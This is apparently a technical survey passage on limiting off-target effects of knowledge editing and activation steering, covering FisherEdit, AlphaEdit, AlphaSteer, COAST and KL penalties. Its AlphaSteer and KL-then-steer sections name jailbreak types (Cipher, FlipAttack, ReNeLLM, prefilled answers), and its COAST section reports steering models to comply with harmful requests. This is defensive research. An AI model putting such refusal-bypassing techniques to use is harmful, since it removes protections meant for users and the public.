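A uniform ridge penalises changes to all weights equally, though some weights affect the model's predictions far more than others. FisherEdit drops the projector and penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to that weight.

The derivation starts from the KL divergence between the original and the edited model on reference text. Let u be the update Δ written as one long vector. For a small u, the divergence is approximately

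KL(0) + gᵀu + ½uᵀHu

where g holds its first derivatives at u = 0 and H its second derivatives.

- KL(0) is zero, because without an update the two models are identical.
- The slope g is also zero. It equals −Σ p ∇log p, summed over the possible next tokens, which is the same as −Σ ∇p. The probabilities always add up to one, so their derivatives add up to zero.
- For H, write s for ∇log p, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the weights. Differentiating log p twice gives ∇²p/p − ssᵀ. Multiplying by −p and summing over tokens removes the first part, again because the probabilities add up to one, and leaves Σ p ssᵀ. This matrix, averaged over the reference inputs, is the Fisher information F.

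What remains is

KL ≈ ½uᵀFu

If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and its only weight is the log-odds of the first token, the Fisher information is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lowering the first probability to 0.88 changes the log-odds by about 0.205, so the formula gives a divergence of ½ × 0.09 × 0.205² ≈ 0.0019 nats. The true value is 0.0020. For a drop to 0.6, the formula gives 0.14 nats, but the true value is 0.23. The approximation is good for small changes but can badly underestimate the divergence for large ones.

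Yang and colleagues can't compute the whole of F. The edited matrix in Llama 3 8B has about 59 million weights, so F would have more than 10¹⁵ entries. They keep only the diagonal, which gives

KL ≈ ½ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²

This ignores how changes to different weights combine. The estimate of each Fᵢⱼ is the squared gradient of the model's loss, averaged over 1,000 MMLU questions.

For a single token, the gradient for one weight is gᵢkⱼ, where kⱼ is the key entry that the weight multiplies and gᵢ is the sensitivity of the loss to the output entry it contributes to. The squared gradient is large only if the key entry is large and the loss is sensitive to that output. AlphaEdit's matrix K₀K₀ᵀ contains information about the keys but none about the outputs.

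FisherEdit then minimises

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + λ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²

Each row of Δ has its own solution,

δᵢ = rᵢK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + λDᵢ)⁻¹

where δᵢ and rᵢ are row i of Δ and R, and Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix with row i of F along its diagonal. The same key entry can therefore be cheap to use for one output and expensive for another.

Preparing the Fisher values took 18 minutes, compared with 10.8 hours for AlphaEdit's projector, but each batch of 100 edits took 9% longer. An update requires more computation as the number of earlier edits grows, and Yang and colleagues tested no more than 1,000 edits.

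### What the Fisher weights add

The table compares four ways of making the same 975 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, ridge of 1 | 99.79 | 90.15 | 73.25 |
| AlphaEdit, ridge of 0.001 | 99.90 | 90.77 | 74.95 |
| Ridge of 0.001 without projector | 99.90 | 91.02 | 72.22 |
| FisherEdit | 99.90 | 90.92 | 75.68 |

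FisherEdit beats AlphaEdit by 2.4 points in specificity and 0.8 in generalization when AlphaEdit uses a ridge of 1. Much of this lead comes from the choice of ridge. With a ridge of 0.001, AlphaEdit trails by 0.7 points in specificity and 0.2 in generalization.

These results also come from single runs. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison at a ridge of 1 three times, shuffling the edits, and specificity was 73.91% for FisherEdit and 73.75% for AlphaEdit. FisherEdit's lead in generalization was larger than before, with 92.68% against AlphaEdit's 90.17%. On the other two main models, FisherEdit's gains were also mostly in generalization, by 6.9 points on Qwen 2.5 7B and 3.7 on Olmo 3 7B, and its specificity was within 0.6 points of AlphaEdit's.

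The results in the table also suggest that the projector helps more than Yang and colleagues say. With a ridge of 0.001, specificity was 2.7 points higher with the projector than without it, and the formulas are otherwise identical. That gain is about three-quarters as large as the 3.5 points that the Fisher weights gained over a uniform ridge. Scores 2.7 points apart could easily look nearly the same on a plot that also shows scores collapsing, but repeated runs are needed to confirm the difference.

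The pattern of the Fisher values does seem to matter, since replacing them with random weights lowered all three scores. When Yang and colleagues replaced only the largest 1% of values with the median, specificity fell by 1.65 points, about half of the advantage over a uniform penalty.

Other facts about the edited subject remain hard to protect. RippleEdits, a test set that checks such facts, includes an edit that changes Sharifah Mazlina's occupation from explorer to music professor. FisherEdit preserved her Malaysian citizenship, but the model edited with AlphaEdit gave her country as Iran. Across 1,000 edits to Olmo, specificity on this test was 42.3% with FisherEdit and 33.4% with AlphaEdit. Most weaker editors scored between 55% and 83%, but far fewer of their edits succeeded.

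### Projecting by curvature

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) offers the best defence of projection so far, though it uses a different projector. Like FisherEdit, it starts from the quadratic ½uᵀFu, but it blocks changes along the directions where this quadratic is steep, while FisherEdit only penalises them.

CrispEdit approximates F with two smaller matrices. One is the average of kkᵀ over the reference text, the same matrix AlphaEdit uses. The other is the average of ggᵀ, which measures how sensitive predictions are to each output direction. The curvature for a pair of input and output directions is roughly the product of their eigenvalues. At each step of fine-tuning, CrispEdit removes the parts of the gradient for which this product is too large.

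Suppose the limit is 0.01. AlphaEdit rules out an input direction with an eigenvalue of 5, but CrispEdit can use it to write to an output direction with an eigenvalue of 0.001, because the product is 0.005. Ikram and colleagues prove that, for exact null spaces in a single layer, every update AlphaEdit allows is also free of curvature. If a layer's outputs on the reference text don't change, the predictions can't change either. But predictions can also stay the same when those outputs change, so CrispEdit allows more updates.

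They first compared projectors on a small image classifier, for which they could compute the exact curvature. They trained it on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing. At the same level of performance on clothing, projecting by curvature preserved more of the performance on digits than projecting by the layer's inputs did. The two-matrix approximation came close to the exact result.

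They then made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. The edited models wrote free-form answers, which a language model graded. This is a harder test than comparing the probabilities of two answers. The table shows their results for CounterFact. Adam-NSCL is an older method that uses a layer's inputs to project fine-tuning steps, much as AlphaEdit projects its edits.

| Method | Edit success, question format (%) | Edit success, bare prompt (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
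|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.2 | 0.3 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 12.3 | 1.6 | 67.4 | 18.0 |
| Adam-NSCL | 19.1 | 1.7 | 68.6 | 16.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 37.5 |
| CrispEdit, all edits at once | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| CrispEdit, successive batches | 66.5 | 39.1 | 67.9 | 73.0 |

Projecting by a layer's inputs did almost nothing to protect the model's skill at school mathematics (GSM8K), while projecting by curvature, as CrispEdit does, preserved it completely. The tradeoff was that CrispEdit's edits succeeded less often on bare prompts, where AlphaEdit scored 11 to 12 points higher. AlphaEdit's lead was at least 33 points on WikiBigEdit, another set of facts, but CrispEdit was ahead on zsRE.

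Ikram and colleagues also ran their fine-tuning without any projection, which clearly damaged the model's general abilities. A projector built from only 100 reference samples was enough to preserve those abilities. This ablation is the most direct evidence that a projection can protect a model by itself, because CrispEdit has no ridge that could also explain the protection.

CrispEdit describes AlphaEdit's projection as too restrictive, while Yang and colleagues found that it restricts almost nothing. The two criticisms are compatible. Protecting every direction that the keys use would leave too little room for edits, so AlphaEdit needs a loose cut-off, but then the projection protects very little. Yang and colleagues didn't include CrispEdit among their twelve baselines, so their results don't show whether it is better to forbid changes along sensitive directions or to penalise them.

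## Can a null-space projection confine activation steering?

AlphaEdit restricts a weight change so that it should have no effect on the keys of a reference set. In June 2025, Sheng and colleagues applied the same restriction to steering in a method called AlphaSteer. AlphaSteer should add a refusal vector for harmful prompts and almost nothing for harmless ones, without the threshold that CAST needs.

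### From a fixed vector to a map

Ordinary steering adds the same vector v to every activation. AlphaSteer multiplies the activation by a matrix Δ and adds the result:

h' = h + λΔh

where λ sets the strength. Δh should be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to v for harmful ones. Sheng and colleagues fitted a separate Δ for each steered layer, using the activation at the last token of each prompt.

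To meet the first condition, they put the activations of harmless prompts in the columns of a matrix H₀ and wrote Δ as DP. P is a projection that removes the directions harmless prompts use, and they computed it from H₀H₀ᵀ, as AlphaEdit does from K₀K₀ᵀ. To meet the second, they put the activations of harmful prompts in H₁, filled a matrix R with copies of v, and chose the D that minimises

‖DPH₁ − R‖² + μ‖DP‖²

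The reference set contained about 14,000 harmless prompts, most of them from Alpaca, and H₁ contained 2,000 harmful ones. The refusal vector was computed from 720 of the harmful prompts, as the average activation of those the model refused minus the average of those it answered.

The solution is

Δ = RH₁ᵀP(PH₁H₁ᵀP + μP)⁺

where ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. This formula is simpler than it looks. Since every column of R is v, the product RH₁ᵀ is v multiplied by a single row, the sum of the harmful activations. The remaining factors change only that row. If wᵀ is the row that comes out at the end, then Δ = vwᵀ, and the steering rule becomes

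h' = h + λ(w·h)v

So AlphaSteer is a gate of the same general form as CAST and DSAS. It always steers along v, and only the coefficient of v depends on the input. That coefficient is 0 or 1 in CAST, between 0 and 1 in DSAS, and the dot product w·h in AlphaSteer, which therefore has no threshold to set. The projection restricts w, and so how the coefficient depends on the activation h, but it doesn't restrict v.

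Suppose activations have two entries and all harmless prompts lie along (1, 0). The projection deletes the first entry, so the gate depends only on the second. If the typical harmful activation is (0.6, 0.8), then, ignoring the ridge term, w has to be (0, 1.25) for the strength to be 1.

| Activation | Strength w·h |
|---|---|
| Harmless, as in the reference set: (1, 0) | 0 |
| Harmless, slightly unusual: (1, 0.04) | 0.05 |
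| Harmful, typical: (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| Harmful, but close to harmless prompts: (0.95, 0.3) | 0.375 |
| Unfamiliar: (0.6, −0.8) | −1 |

The fourth row is a partial miss, because the gate can't use the part of a harmful activation that resembles harmless ones. The last row shows a risk of using a linear gate, which has no lower limit and so could push an unfamiliar prompt away from refusal. The regression doesn't prevent this, though Sheng and colleagues' tests don't suggest it happens often. DSAS avoids the risk by keeping its gate between 0 and 1.

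When Sheng and colleagues replaced the linear map with a more flexible gate, a small neural network, Llama 3.1 refused slightly more attacks, but its average score on the utility tests described below fell from 67.3 to 56.1. They suspect overfitting.

### Tests against jailbreaks

Chat models already refuse most plainly worded harmful requests, so Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a request or add text to get past a model's refusals. They applied seven kinds of jailbreak to 100 harmful questions, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal.

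They measured off-target change with the same four benchmarks as for CAST: XSTest, AlpacaEval, and 100 problems each from GSM8K and MATH500. The utility score is the average of the four. The table compares AlphaSteer with adding the same refusal vector to every prompt.

| Model | Attacks refused (%): unsteered | Attacks refused (%): plain vector | Attacks refused (%): AlphaSteer | Utility: unsteered | Utility: plain vector | Utility: AlphaSteer |
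|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48.0 | 100.0 | 91.9 | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 20.6 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 24.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer removed at least 97% of the utility loss that the plain vector caused, but it also lowered the refusal rate by 8.1 percentage points on Llama, 2.7 on Qwen and 1.2 on Gemma. The remaining utility losses on Qwen and Gemma are under two points, too small to interpret because a single maths problem is worth a full point on its benchmark.

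Almost three-quarters of Llama's lost refusals came from one attack, Cipher, which hides the request in a code. Llama refused 63% of these prompts with AlphaSteer and all of them with the plain vector. Some of the misses may be harmless, since models often respond to coded prompts with nonsense, and the judge, GPT-4o, counted only explicit refusals as safe. Another judge, Llama Guard 3, rated every Cipher answer safe even without steering, but Sheng and colleagues argue that it overlooks answers that go along with the attack.

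Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data was less selective than AlphaSteer. Training Llama to refuse the harmful prompts took 20 minutes, compared with AlphaSteer's 90 seconds. The fine-tuned model refused 68.6% of the attacks, and its utility score fell to 56.9.

Neither the seven attack types nor the 100 questions appeared in the training data, so the gate recognised more than memorised prompts. But the questions came from AdvBench, a collection that also supplied 420 of the harmful training prompts. On WildGuardTest, a separate set of harmful requests, the refusal rate rose from 70.5% to 100%.

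The gate has no threshold, but the model's response to it can be abrupt. Sheng and colleagues also tried FlipAttack, which scrambles the order of characters or words. At a strength of 0.4, Llama refused 2% of the prompts in one version of the attack and none in another. At the default strength of 0.5, it refused 99% and 84%. For these prompts, the gate was evidently producing a push close to the smallest one that works. An average over familiar attacks is therefore weak evidence of how far the push will exceed that minimum on new ones.

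### How many directions to protect

Like AlphaEdit, AlphaSteer has to treat small eigenvalues of the reference matrix as zero. It does this for a fixed share of the eigenvalues, starting with the smallest, rather than for all those below a fixed cut-off. Sheng and colleagues usually set this share to 60%. Llama's activations have 4,096 entries, so at 60% the projection removes the 1,638 directions that harmless prompts use most, and the gate reads the other 2,458.

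They chose the share and the layers to steer from plots of the length of Δh for harmless and harmful prompts, looking for settings that separated the two groups. Separation can't have been the only criterion, because they report that it improves as the share increases, while their scores show that a high share damages the model.

| Eigenvalues treated as zero (Llama 3.1, 8B) | Directions removed | Attacks refused (%) | Utility |
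|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,686 | 81.8 | 67.4 |
| 30% | 2,867 | 92.4 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 1,638 | 91.9 | 67.3 |
| 90% | 410 | 97.9 | 63.4 |
| 99% | 41 | 98.8 | 42.1 |

Removing more directions protects more harmless text but leaves the gate fewer directions for detecting harmful requests. Keeping anywhere from 30% to 60% of the directions gives similar results. With only 10% kept, the model refused 63% of ReNeLLM attacks, compared with 100% at the default setting. ReNeLLM disguises harmful requests as everyday tasks such as editing a table, so their activations probably lie mostly along directions that harmless prompts also use. With 99% kept, the model solved only 33% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 84% at the default.

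The size of the reference set matters at least as much. With 3,000 harmless prompts instead of 14,000, Llama's utility score fell from 67.3 to 52.9. With 1,000 prompts, GSM8K accuracy fell to 46%, while the model refused 99.7% of the attacks. The gate had become less selective and was also pushing harmless prompts towards refusal.

Sheng and colleagues explain this by coverage, the share of a new harmless activation's squared length that lies within the protected directions. With the full reference set, coverage in Llama averaged 96 to 99%, depending on the layer. Removing all maths problems from the reference set did little harm to maths scores because coverage of maths prompts fell only from 97% to 92%. Maths prompts share most of their directions with other harmless text. With smaller reference sets, coverage was lower on all the benchmarks.

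*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in two models that also read images. Utility rose steadily with the number of harmless examples, although in these models using few examples reduced it only slightly.

### When examples are few

The clearest evidence against AlphaSteer is a comparison by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, who tested it against their own gate, DSAS, on reducing toxic text. They varied the strength of each method and plotted toxicity against lost capability. DSAS gave the better trade-off on all three models, by the widest margin on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

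The table adds AlphaSteer to their toxicity results for CAA, the plain vector, under the same limits on lost capability.

| Toxic completions (%) | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Gemma 2, 2B | Qwen 2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Plain vector, no gate | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Plain vector with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

On two of the three models, AlphaSteer did worse than a plain vector with no gate. In Sheng and colleagues' results, by contrast, the plain vector ruined the model and AlphaSteer left it almost intact.

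The two tests differ most obviously in the amount of data. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues designed theirs for cases where examples are scarce, with 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences for training. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts and 2,000 harmful ones, and in their own tests AlphaSteer lost much of its selectivity with 1,000 harmless prompts. Thirty-two sentences can span at most 32 of an activation's thousands of directions. Any other direction that the projection removes is an arbitrary choice, and activations from new harmless text will often fall outside the protected directions.

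Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also blame overfitting, but they attribute it to the size of Δ, a square matrix whose number of parameters grows with the square of the activation's length. This overstates the problem if they followed the original formula, because the fitted matrix is then always vwᵀ and the gate has only one weight per entry of the activation, the same number as a DSAS probe.

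The gates differ more in which activation directions they use. The DSAS gate depends only on the five main components of its training activations. AlphaSteer does almost the opposite, using only the directions that harmless text uses least. With thousands of examples, those can be the directions that distinguish harmful requests. But 32 examples are too few to show which directions harmless text leaves unused, so the gate may be responding to noise. This explanation follows from the two formulas, but neither paper tested it.

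The tasks also differed. Sheng and colleagues wanted the model to refuse whole prompts, while Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues wanted it to continue a provocative prompt without toxic language. A per-token gate like DSAS suits the second task well, whereas AlphaSteer's training activations normally come from the end of a prompt. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues adjusted for this by training AlphaSteer on activations averaged over all tokens, which improved its results. Each group also chose the settings when it tested its own method against a rival's.

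DSAS is therefore the better choice when there are only a few dozen examples. With thousands, AlphaSteer's results on jailbreaks are stronger than any reported for DSAS, but neither paper compares the two methods with that much data.

### Do the doubts about weight projections apply?

AlphaEdit's projection did little because it removed only a few dozen of 14,336 directions on Llama 3 8B. AlphaSteer's default setting is much more restrictive, removing 40% of the directions.

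The results at different settings suggest that the strength of the projection matters. Treating 99% of the eigenvalues as zero protects 41 directions, about as many as AlphaEdit protects, and gave a utility score of 42.1, closer to the plain vector's 29.1 than to the unsteered model's 67.1. Protecting 1,638 directions raised the score to 67.3. The projection therefore seems to account for most of AlphaSteer's success in preserving utility. This is an inference, since Sheng and colleagues didn't remove the projector or test the ridge term separately, as Yang and colleagues did for AlphaEdit.

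AlphaSteer can use a strict projection because it needs less from the remaining directions than AlphaEdit does. It only has to distinguish two large groups of prompts, and a small part of the activation can be enough for that. AlphaEdit has to produce a particular output for every edited key, even one that lies almost entirely within the protected directions.

AlphaEdit's leakage builds up over thousands of edits. This shouldn't happen in the same form with steering, because Sheng and colleagues fit each layer's Δ once and never add to it. But they steer several layers, so a small push on a harmless prompt in one layer changes the activation that the next steered layer receives. These effects could add up within a single pass through the model, although the utility scores suggest they stayed small on the benchmarks.

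The constraint protects harmless prompts only as far as they resemble the examples in the reference set, and the drop in utility with fewer examples directly supports this. Harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones are also likely to be difficult. On XSTest, which contains such prompts, AlphaSteer lowered the share that the models answered by 1.2 points on Llama, 1.6 on Qwen and 2.8 on Gemma. However, the reference set included 4,000 prompts from Coconot, a dataset about when models should decline a request, and these may have helped the gate handle such prompts.

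### Weighing directions instead of removing them

A projection treats each direction as either protected or free. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) presents COAST, a method that instead gives each direction a penalty that depends on how much ordinary activations use it.

COAST fixes how closely the steered activation must line up with a target direction d and then looks for the least disruptive activation that does so. It first scales h to length 1. The steered activation x must also have length 1, and its dot product with d must equal a chosen value a. Moving from h to x changes the activation's alignment with any other feature, represented by a direction f, by f·(x − h). Averaging the square of this change over all features gives

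(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a complete list of the features, so Nguyen and colleagues replace Σ with the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. Up to scaling, this is the kind of matrix from which AlphaSteer computes its projection. COAST uses all the eigenvalues as costs, much as MEMIT does when it edits weights.

Suppose d is (1, 0, 0), h is (0, 0.6, 0.8), and a is 0.6. Rotating h straight towards d, the shortest route, gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Now suppose ordinary text uses the second direction heavily, so a change along it carries ten times the penalty of an equal change along the third. The solution with the lowest penalty is then about (0.6, 0.576, 0.555). It changes the second entry by only 0.024 instead of 0.12 but changes the third by more, and the total penalty from these two entries falls from 0.170 to 0.066. If all directions carry the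 same penalty, the lowest-penalty solution is the plain rotation, an existing method called Slerp.

AlphaSteer's projection limits which components of the activation affect the gate, and so determines which inputs are steered. COAST instead limits where steering can move the activation, whatever the input. It could therefore reduce off-target changes in behaviour even on the intended inputs, which no gate on inputs can do.

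Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They steered the models to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what Sheng and colleagues intended. They measured lost capability on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. At the same rate of compliance, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with ordinary vector addition. Compliance was up to 30% higher with COAST than with Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane.

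The comparison with Slerp shows how much the weighting itself contributes, and the answer is very little. These are averages over all steering strengths.

| Slerp → COAST | Compliance with harmful requests (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 51.7 → 52.1 | 66.0 → 65.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 52.7 → 54.8 | 60.1 → 60.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 7.6 → 6.9 | 71.4 → 71.4 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 19.3 → 19.5 | 71.9 → 72.2 |

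Only the smaller Llama gained more than half a point in compliance, and accuracy never changed by more than 0.4 points. These differences could easily be chance on benchmarks this small. COAST might do better with a more exact solution to its optimisation problem. Nguyen and colleagues take a single optimisation step from the Slerp solution to save time, which keeps the slowdown to between 0.9 and 4%.

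Most of the advantage over ordinary vector addition must then come from something that Slerp and COAST share. One candidate is that both preserve the length of the activation. Another is that Nguyen and colleagues multiply a by the absolute value of the cosine between each token's activation and the target direction d, so activations nearly orthogonal to d hardly change. This acts as a soft gate, and it may protect the model more than Σ does.

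As further support for the weighting, Nguyen and colleagues report that their weighted distance had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on all six benchmarks in the Qwen model. But the data points came from two methods at many strengths, and stronger steering both moves activations further and damages the model more. An unweighted distance might therefore have correlated just as well.

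## What does a KL penalty against the base model protect, and what does it cost?

Projections such as AlphaEdit's hold a layer's outputs steady in the hope that the model's answers will then stay steady too. A KL penalty acts on the answers directly, through a second term in the training objective:

L = L_task + λ KL

L_task is the usual training loss, the average negative log-probability of each next token in the training examples. The KL term is the divergence between the predictions of the model in training and those of a frozen copy of the original, and λ sets how heavily it is weighted. Kaczér and colleagues point out that if the update is a LoRA, one extra pass with the LoRA switched off gives the frozen copy's predictions and needs very little extra memory.

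Values of λ from different papers aren't comparable. Some researchers sum the divergence over all tokens and others average it, so a weight of 0.1 in one paper could be stricter than a weight of 4 in another.

### The direction of the divergence

KL(original‖new) is large when the new model almost never gives an answer that the original often gave, and KL(new‖original) is large when the new model often gives an answer that the original almost never gave. If there are two possible tokens and the probability of one rises from 0.001 to 0.5, KL(original‖new) is 0.69 nats and KL(new‖original) is 2.76 nats. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the two figures swap.

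Fine-tuning mostly raises the probability of tokens that were unlikely before, so the direction affects how much the model can learn. For a single token this has an exact answer, assuming that training can set every probability freely. Let p₀ be the original probability of the token in the training example and p its probability after training. With KL(original‖new), the loss is lowest at

p = (1 + λp₀) / (1 + λ)

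With KL(new‖original), it is lowest where

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + 1/(λp)

The table shows the resulting p when the penalty applies to the same token that the model is learning.

| Original probability of the token | KL(original‖new), λ = 0.1 | KL(original‖new), λ = 1 | KL(new‖original), λ = 0.1 | KL(new‖original), λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 91% | 50% | 97% | 18% |
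| One in a million | 91% | 50% | 69% | 9% |

A token's probability under the original model hardly affects how difficult it is to learn with KL(original‖new), but with KL(new‖original), tokens that the original model had practically ruled out are much harder to learn. Shortfalls in the probability of each correct token also compound over a long answer. If ten tokens each have a probability of 69%, the model gets all ten right only about 2% of the time.

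### Training inputs or a reference set

Suppose the aim is again to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. A penalty on the training inputs opposes the change that the training loss encourages, so the result is a compromise like those in the table. A penalty on a separate reference set, such as questions about other buildings, needn't conflict with the training loss. In practice, some conflict usually remains because both sets of inputs pass through the same weights.

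A penalty on the training inputs protects other inputs only to the extent that a model that changes less on its training data also changes less elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues found this pattern in a small network trained on simple images, where divergence on the training data was the best predictor of forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested for it in two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, models that diverged more also lost more of their ability to do mathematics and follow instructions, but on the other, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation comes from only six data points, so neither result is firm.

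A penalty on a reference set at least measures the change it is meant to prevent. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on how much performance on earlier tasks can change when the divergence on prompts from those tasks is small. The proof has three steps:

- The change in average score can't exceed the total variation distance between the old and new distributions over whole answers, if scores run from 0 to 1. That distance is at most √(½ KL).
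- The KL divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at its tokens.
- For answers of H tokens with an average divergence of D per token, the change in score is therefore at most √(½HD).

The guarantee is weak for answers of ordinary length. Over 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.001 nats per token still allows the score to change by up to 22 percentage points. At 0.02 nats, the bound reaches 100 points and so rules out nothing. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most of the 48 ways of fine-tuning a model produced a divergence from the base model of 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token, and helpfulness collapsed beyond 0.3. Most of these models were still useful, so the real change in performance can be much smaller than the bound allows.

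### Editing facts under a KL constraint

*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) was an early use of the reference-set form to edit facts. They trained a second network to predict the weight change for each edit. Each edit had to succeed while the total KL(original‖new) on other inputs from the dataset stayed below a margin m. A very small margin could make every edit impossible, so they started with a loose one and multiplied it by 0.8 whenever more than 90% of edits succeeded.

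They also trained a version that limited the ordinary distance between the old and new weights instead of the KL divergence. They tested both versions on a fact-checking model, which labels statements true or false, and on a question-answering model.

| Percentage of predictions | Fact-checking: edits that succeed | Fact-checking: other predictions kept | Fact-checking: paraphrases that follow the edit | Questions: edits that succeed | Questions: other predictions kept | Questions: paraphrases that follow the edit |
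|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers | 100.0 | 87.0 | 95.6 | 100.0 | 67.6 | 97.8 |
| Limit on weight change | 99.1 | 45.1 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 46.7 | 97.2 |
| Limit on KL | 98.8 | 98.1 | 82.7 | 94.7 | 98.7 | 86.5 |
| Limit on KL, paraphrases in training | 98.5 | 98.6 | 95.3 | 94.1 | 98.6 | 91.2 |

Limiting the weight change preserved fewer than half of the other predictions, which is worse than random guessing on a true-or-false task. Like a uniform ridge penalty, a limit on the plain distance between the old and new weights ignores how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. FisherEdit's penalty accounts for that sensitivity.

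The KL constraint preserved 98 to 99% of other predictions, but on fact-checking, edits carried over to only 83% of paraphrases, compared with 99% under the limit on weight change. Adding paraphrases of the edited statement to the training data closed most of this gap without any extra off-target change. The penalty had apparently kept edits from carrying over to paraphrases that nobody had marked as intended inputs. De Cao and colleagues tested retention on held-out examples from the same dataset as the reference inputs, so the retention figures don't show how well the constraint protects other kinds of text.

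A reference set for a general language model can be ordinary text. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) fine-tunes models on small synthetic datasets and adds a KL penalty to each update, computed on 100 sentences from a pool of 10,000 taken mostly from Wikipedia and the rest from books. If no suitable text is available, the model can generate its own. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a model's samples approximate its original training data well enough to be used in its place. The paper also found that a KL penalty on these samples prevents forgetting better than ordinary next-token training on them. One likely reason is that the KL term compares the probabilities of every possible next token, while next-token training uses only the token that appears.

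### Training a model to tolerate steering

A KL penalty can also reduce the side effects of a steering vector. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, introduced KL-then-steer, which fine-tunes the model before anyone uses the vector. During training they add steering vectors to the activations and minimise

KL(steered new model ‖ unsteered original)

on ordinary questions. The model learns to answer such questions normally even while a vector is pushing its activations. They drew the vectors from many concepts, such as crime and anger, with random strengths in both directions, and left some batches unsteered so that the model would also work without a vector.

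This training could in principle teach the model to cancel steering everywhere, even on the intended inputs. Stickland and colleagues found that it didn't. They attribute this to the choice of data, since the ordinary questions used in training look quite different from the jailbreaks that steering was intended for. The method therefore confines steering without a detector, but only to the extent that intended inputs differ from the reference set.

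They tested it on Llama 2 7B Chat with a vector that makes the model more cautious. They attacked the model with hand-written jailbreak prompts and with a stronger attack that writes the start of the model's answer. They measured the off-target change with MT-Bench, which scores helpfulness out of 10 on 80 multi-turn questions.

| Steering strength | Jailbreaks that succeed (%): original → trained | Prefilled answers that succeed (%): original → trained | MT-Bench: original → trained |
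|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 → 20.4 | 92 → 90 | 6.53 → 6.63 |
| 0.5 | 19.3 → 17.7 | 86 → 88 | 6.05 → 6.43 |
| 0.75 | 17.6 → 17.6 | 74 → 74 | 4.67 → 5.17 |

At strength 0.5, steering lowered the original model's MT-Bench score by 0.48 points, while the trained model with steering scored only 0.10 points below the unsteered original. At 0.75, the intended effect was the same in both models, but the training removed only about a quarter of the damage. The intended effect was small. Even the strongest steering left most prefilled attacks successful, and at strength 0.5 it prevented few of the jailbreaks that worked without steering. Each prefilled attack used one of 50 requests, so a difference of two percentage points is one request.

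Stickland and colleagues also steered the same trained model with a vector against sycophancy, which here means picking whichever answer the user suggests. At the same steering strength, the trained model picked the suggested answer less often than the original model and answered correctly more often. The protection therefore carried over to a vector with a different purpose.

The KL-then-steer paper proposes the method as a companion to a gate, because it limits the damage when the gate opens on the wrong input. One of the paper's gates, a probe on the model's activations, classified only 80% of the MT-Bench questions as safe. Llama Guard 2, a separate and larger classifier, classified all of them as safe. With Llama Guard 2 as the gate, the original model did about as well as the KL-then-steer model did without a gate. The extra training is therefore most useful when the detector is small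 and unreliable.

### How heavy can the penalty be?

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find a direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. Their training objective includes a retain loss, KL(original‖changed) on harmless instructions, averaged over about 30 tokens. This loss keeps the intervention from changing answers unrelated to refusal.

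In a test on one model, Qwen 2.5 3B, side effects on four benchmarks kept falling as the weight of the KL penalty rose to 4, while the intended effect fell only slightly. Above 4, the intended effect dropped sharply. The penalty covered only harmless instructions and the intended effect concerned other instructions, but the same direction acts on both. A single direction leaves little room to change one kind of answer without changing the other, so a large enough weight favours a direction that does almost nothing.

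Across seven models, accuracy on a truthfulness benchmark fell an average of 40% less with the learned direction than with the usual direction computed from average activations. Part of this improvement may come from learning the direction by gradient descent rather than from the retain loss. The test of different weights is better evidence for the effect of the retain loss, but it covers only one model.

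### Emergent misalignment and KL on the training inputs

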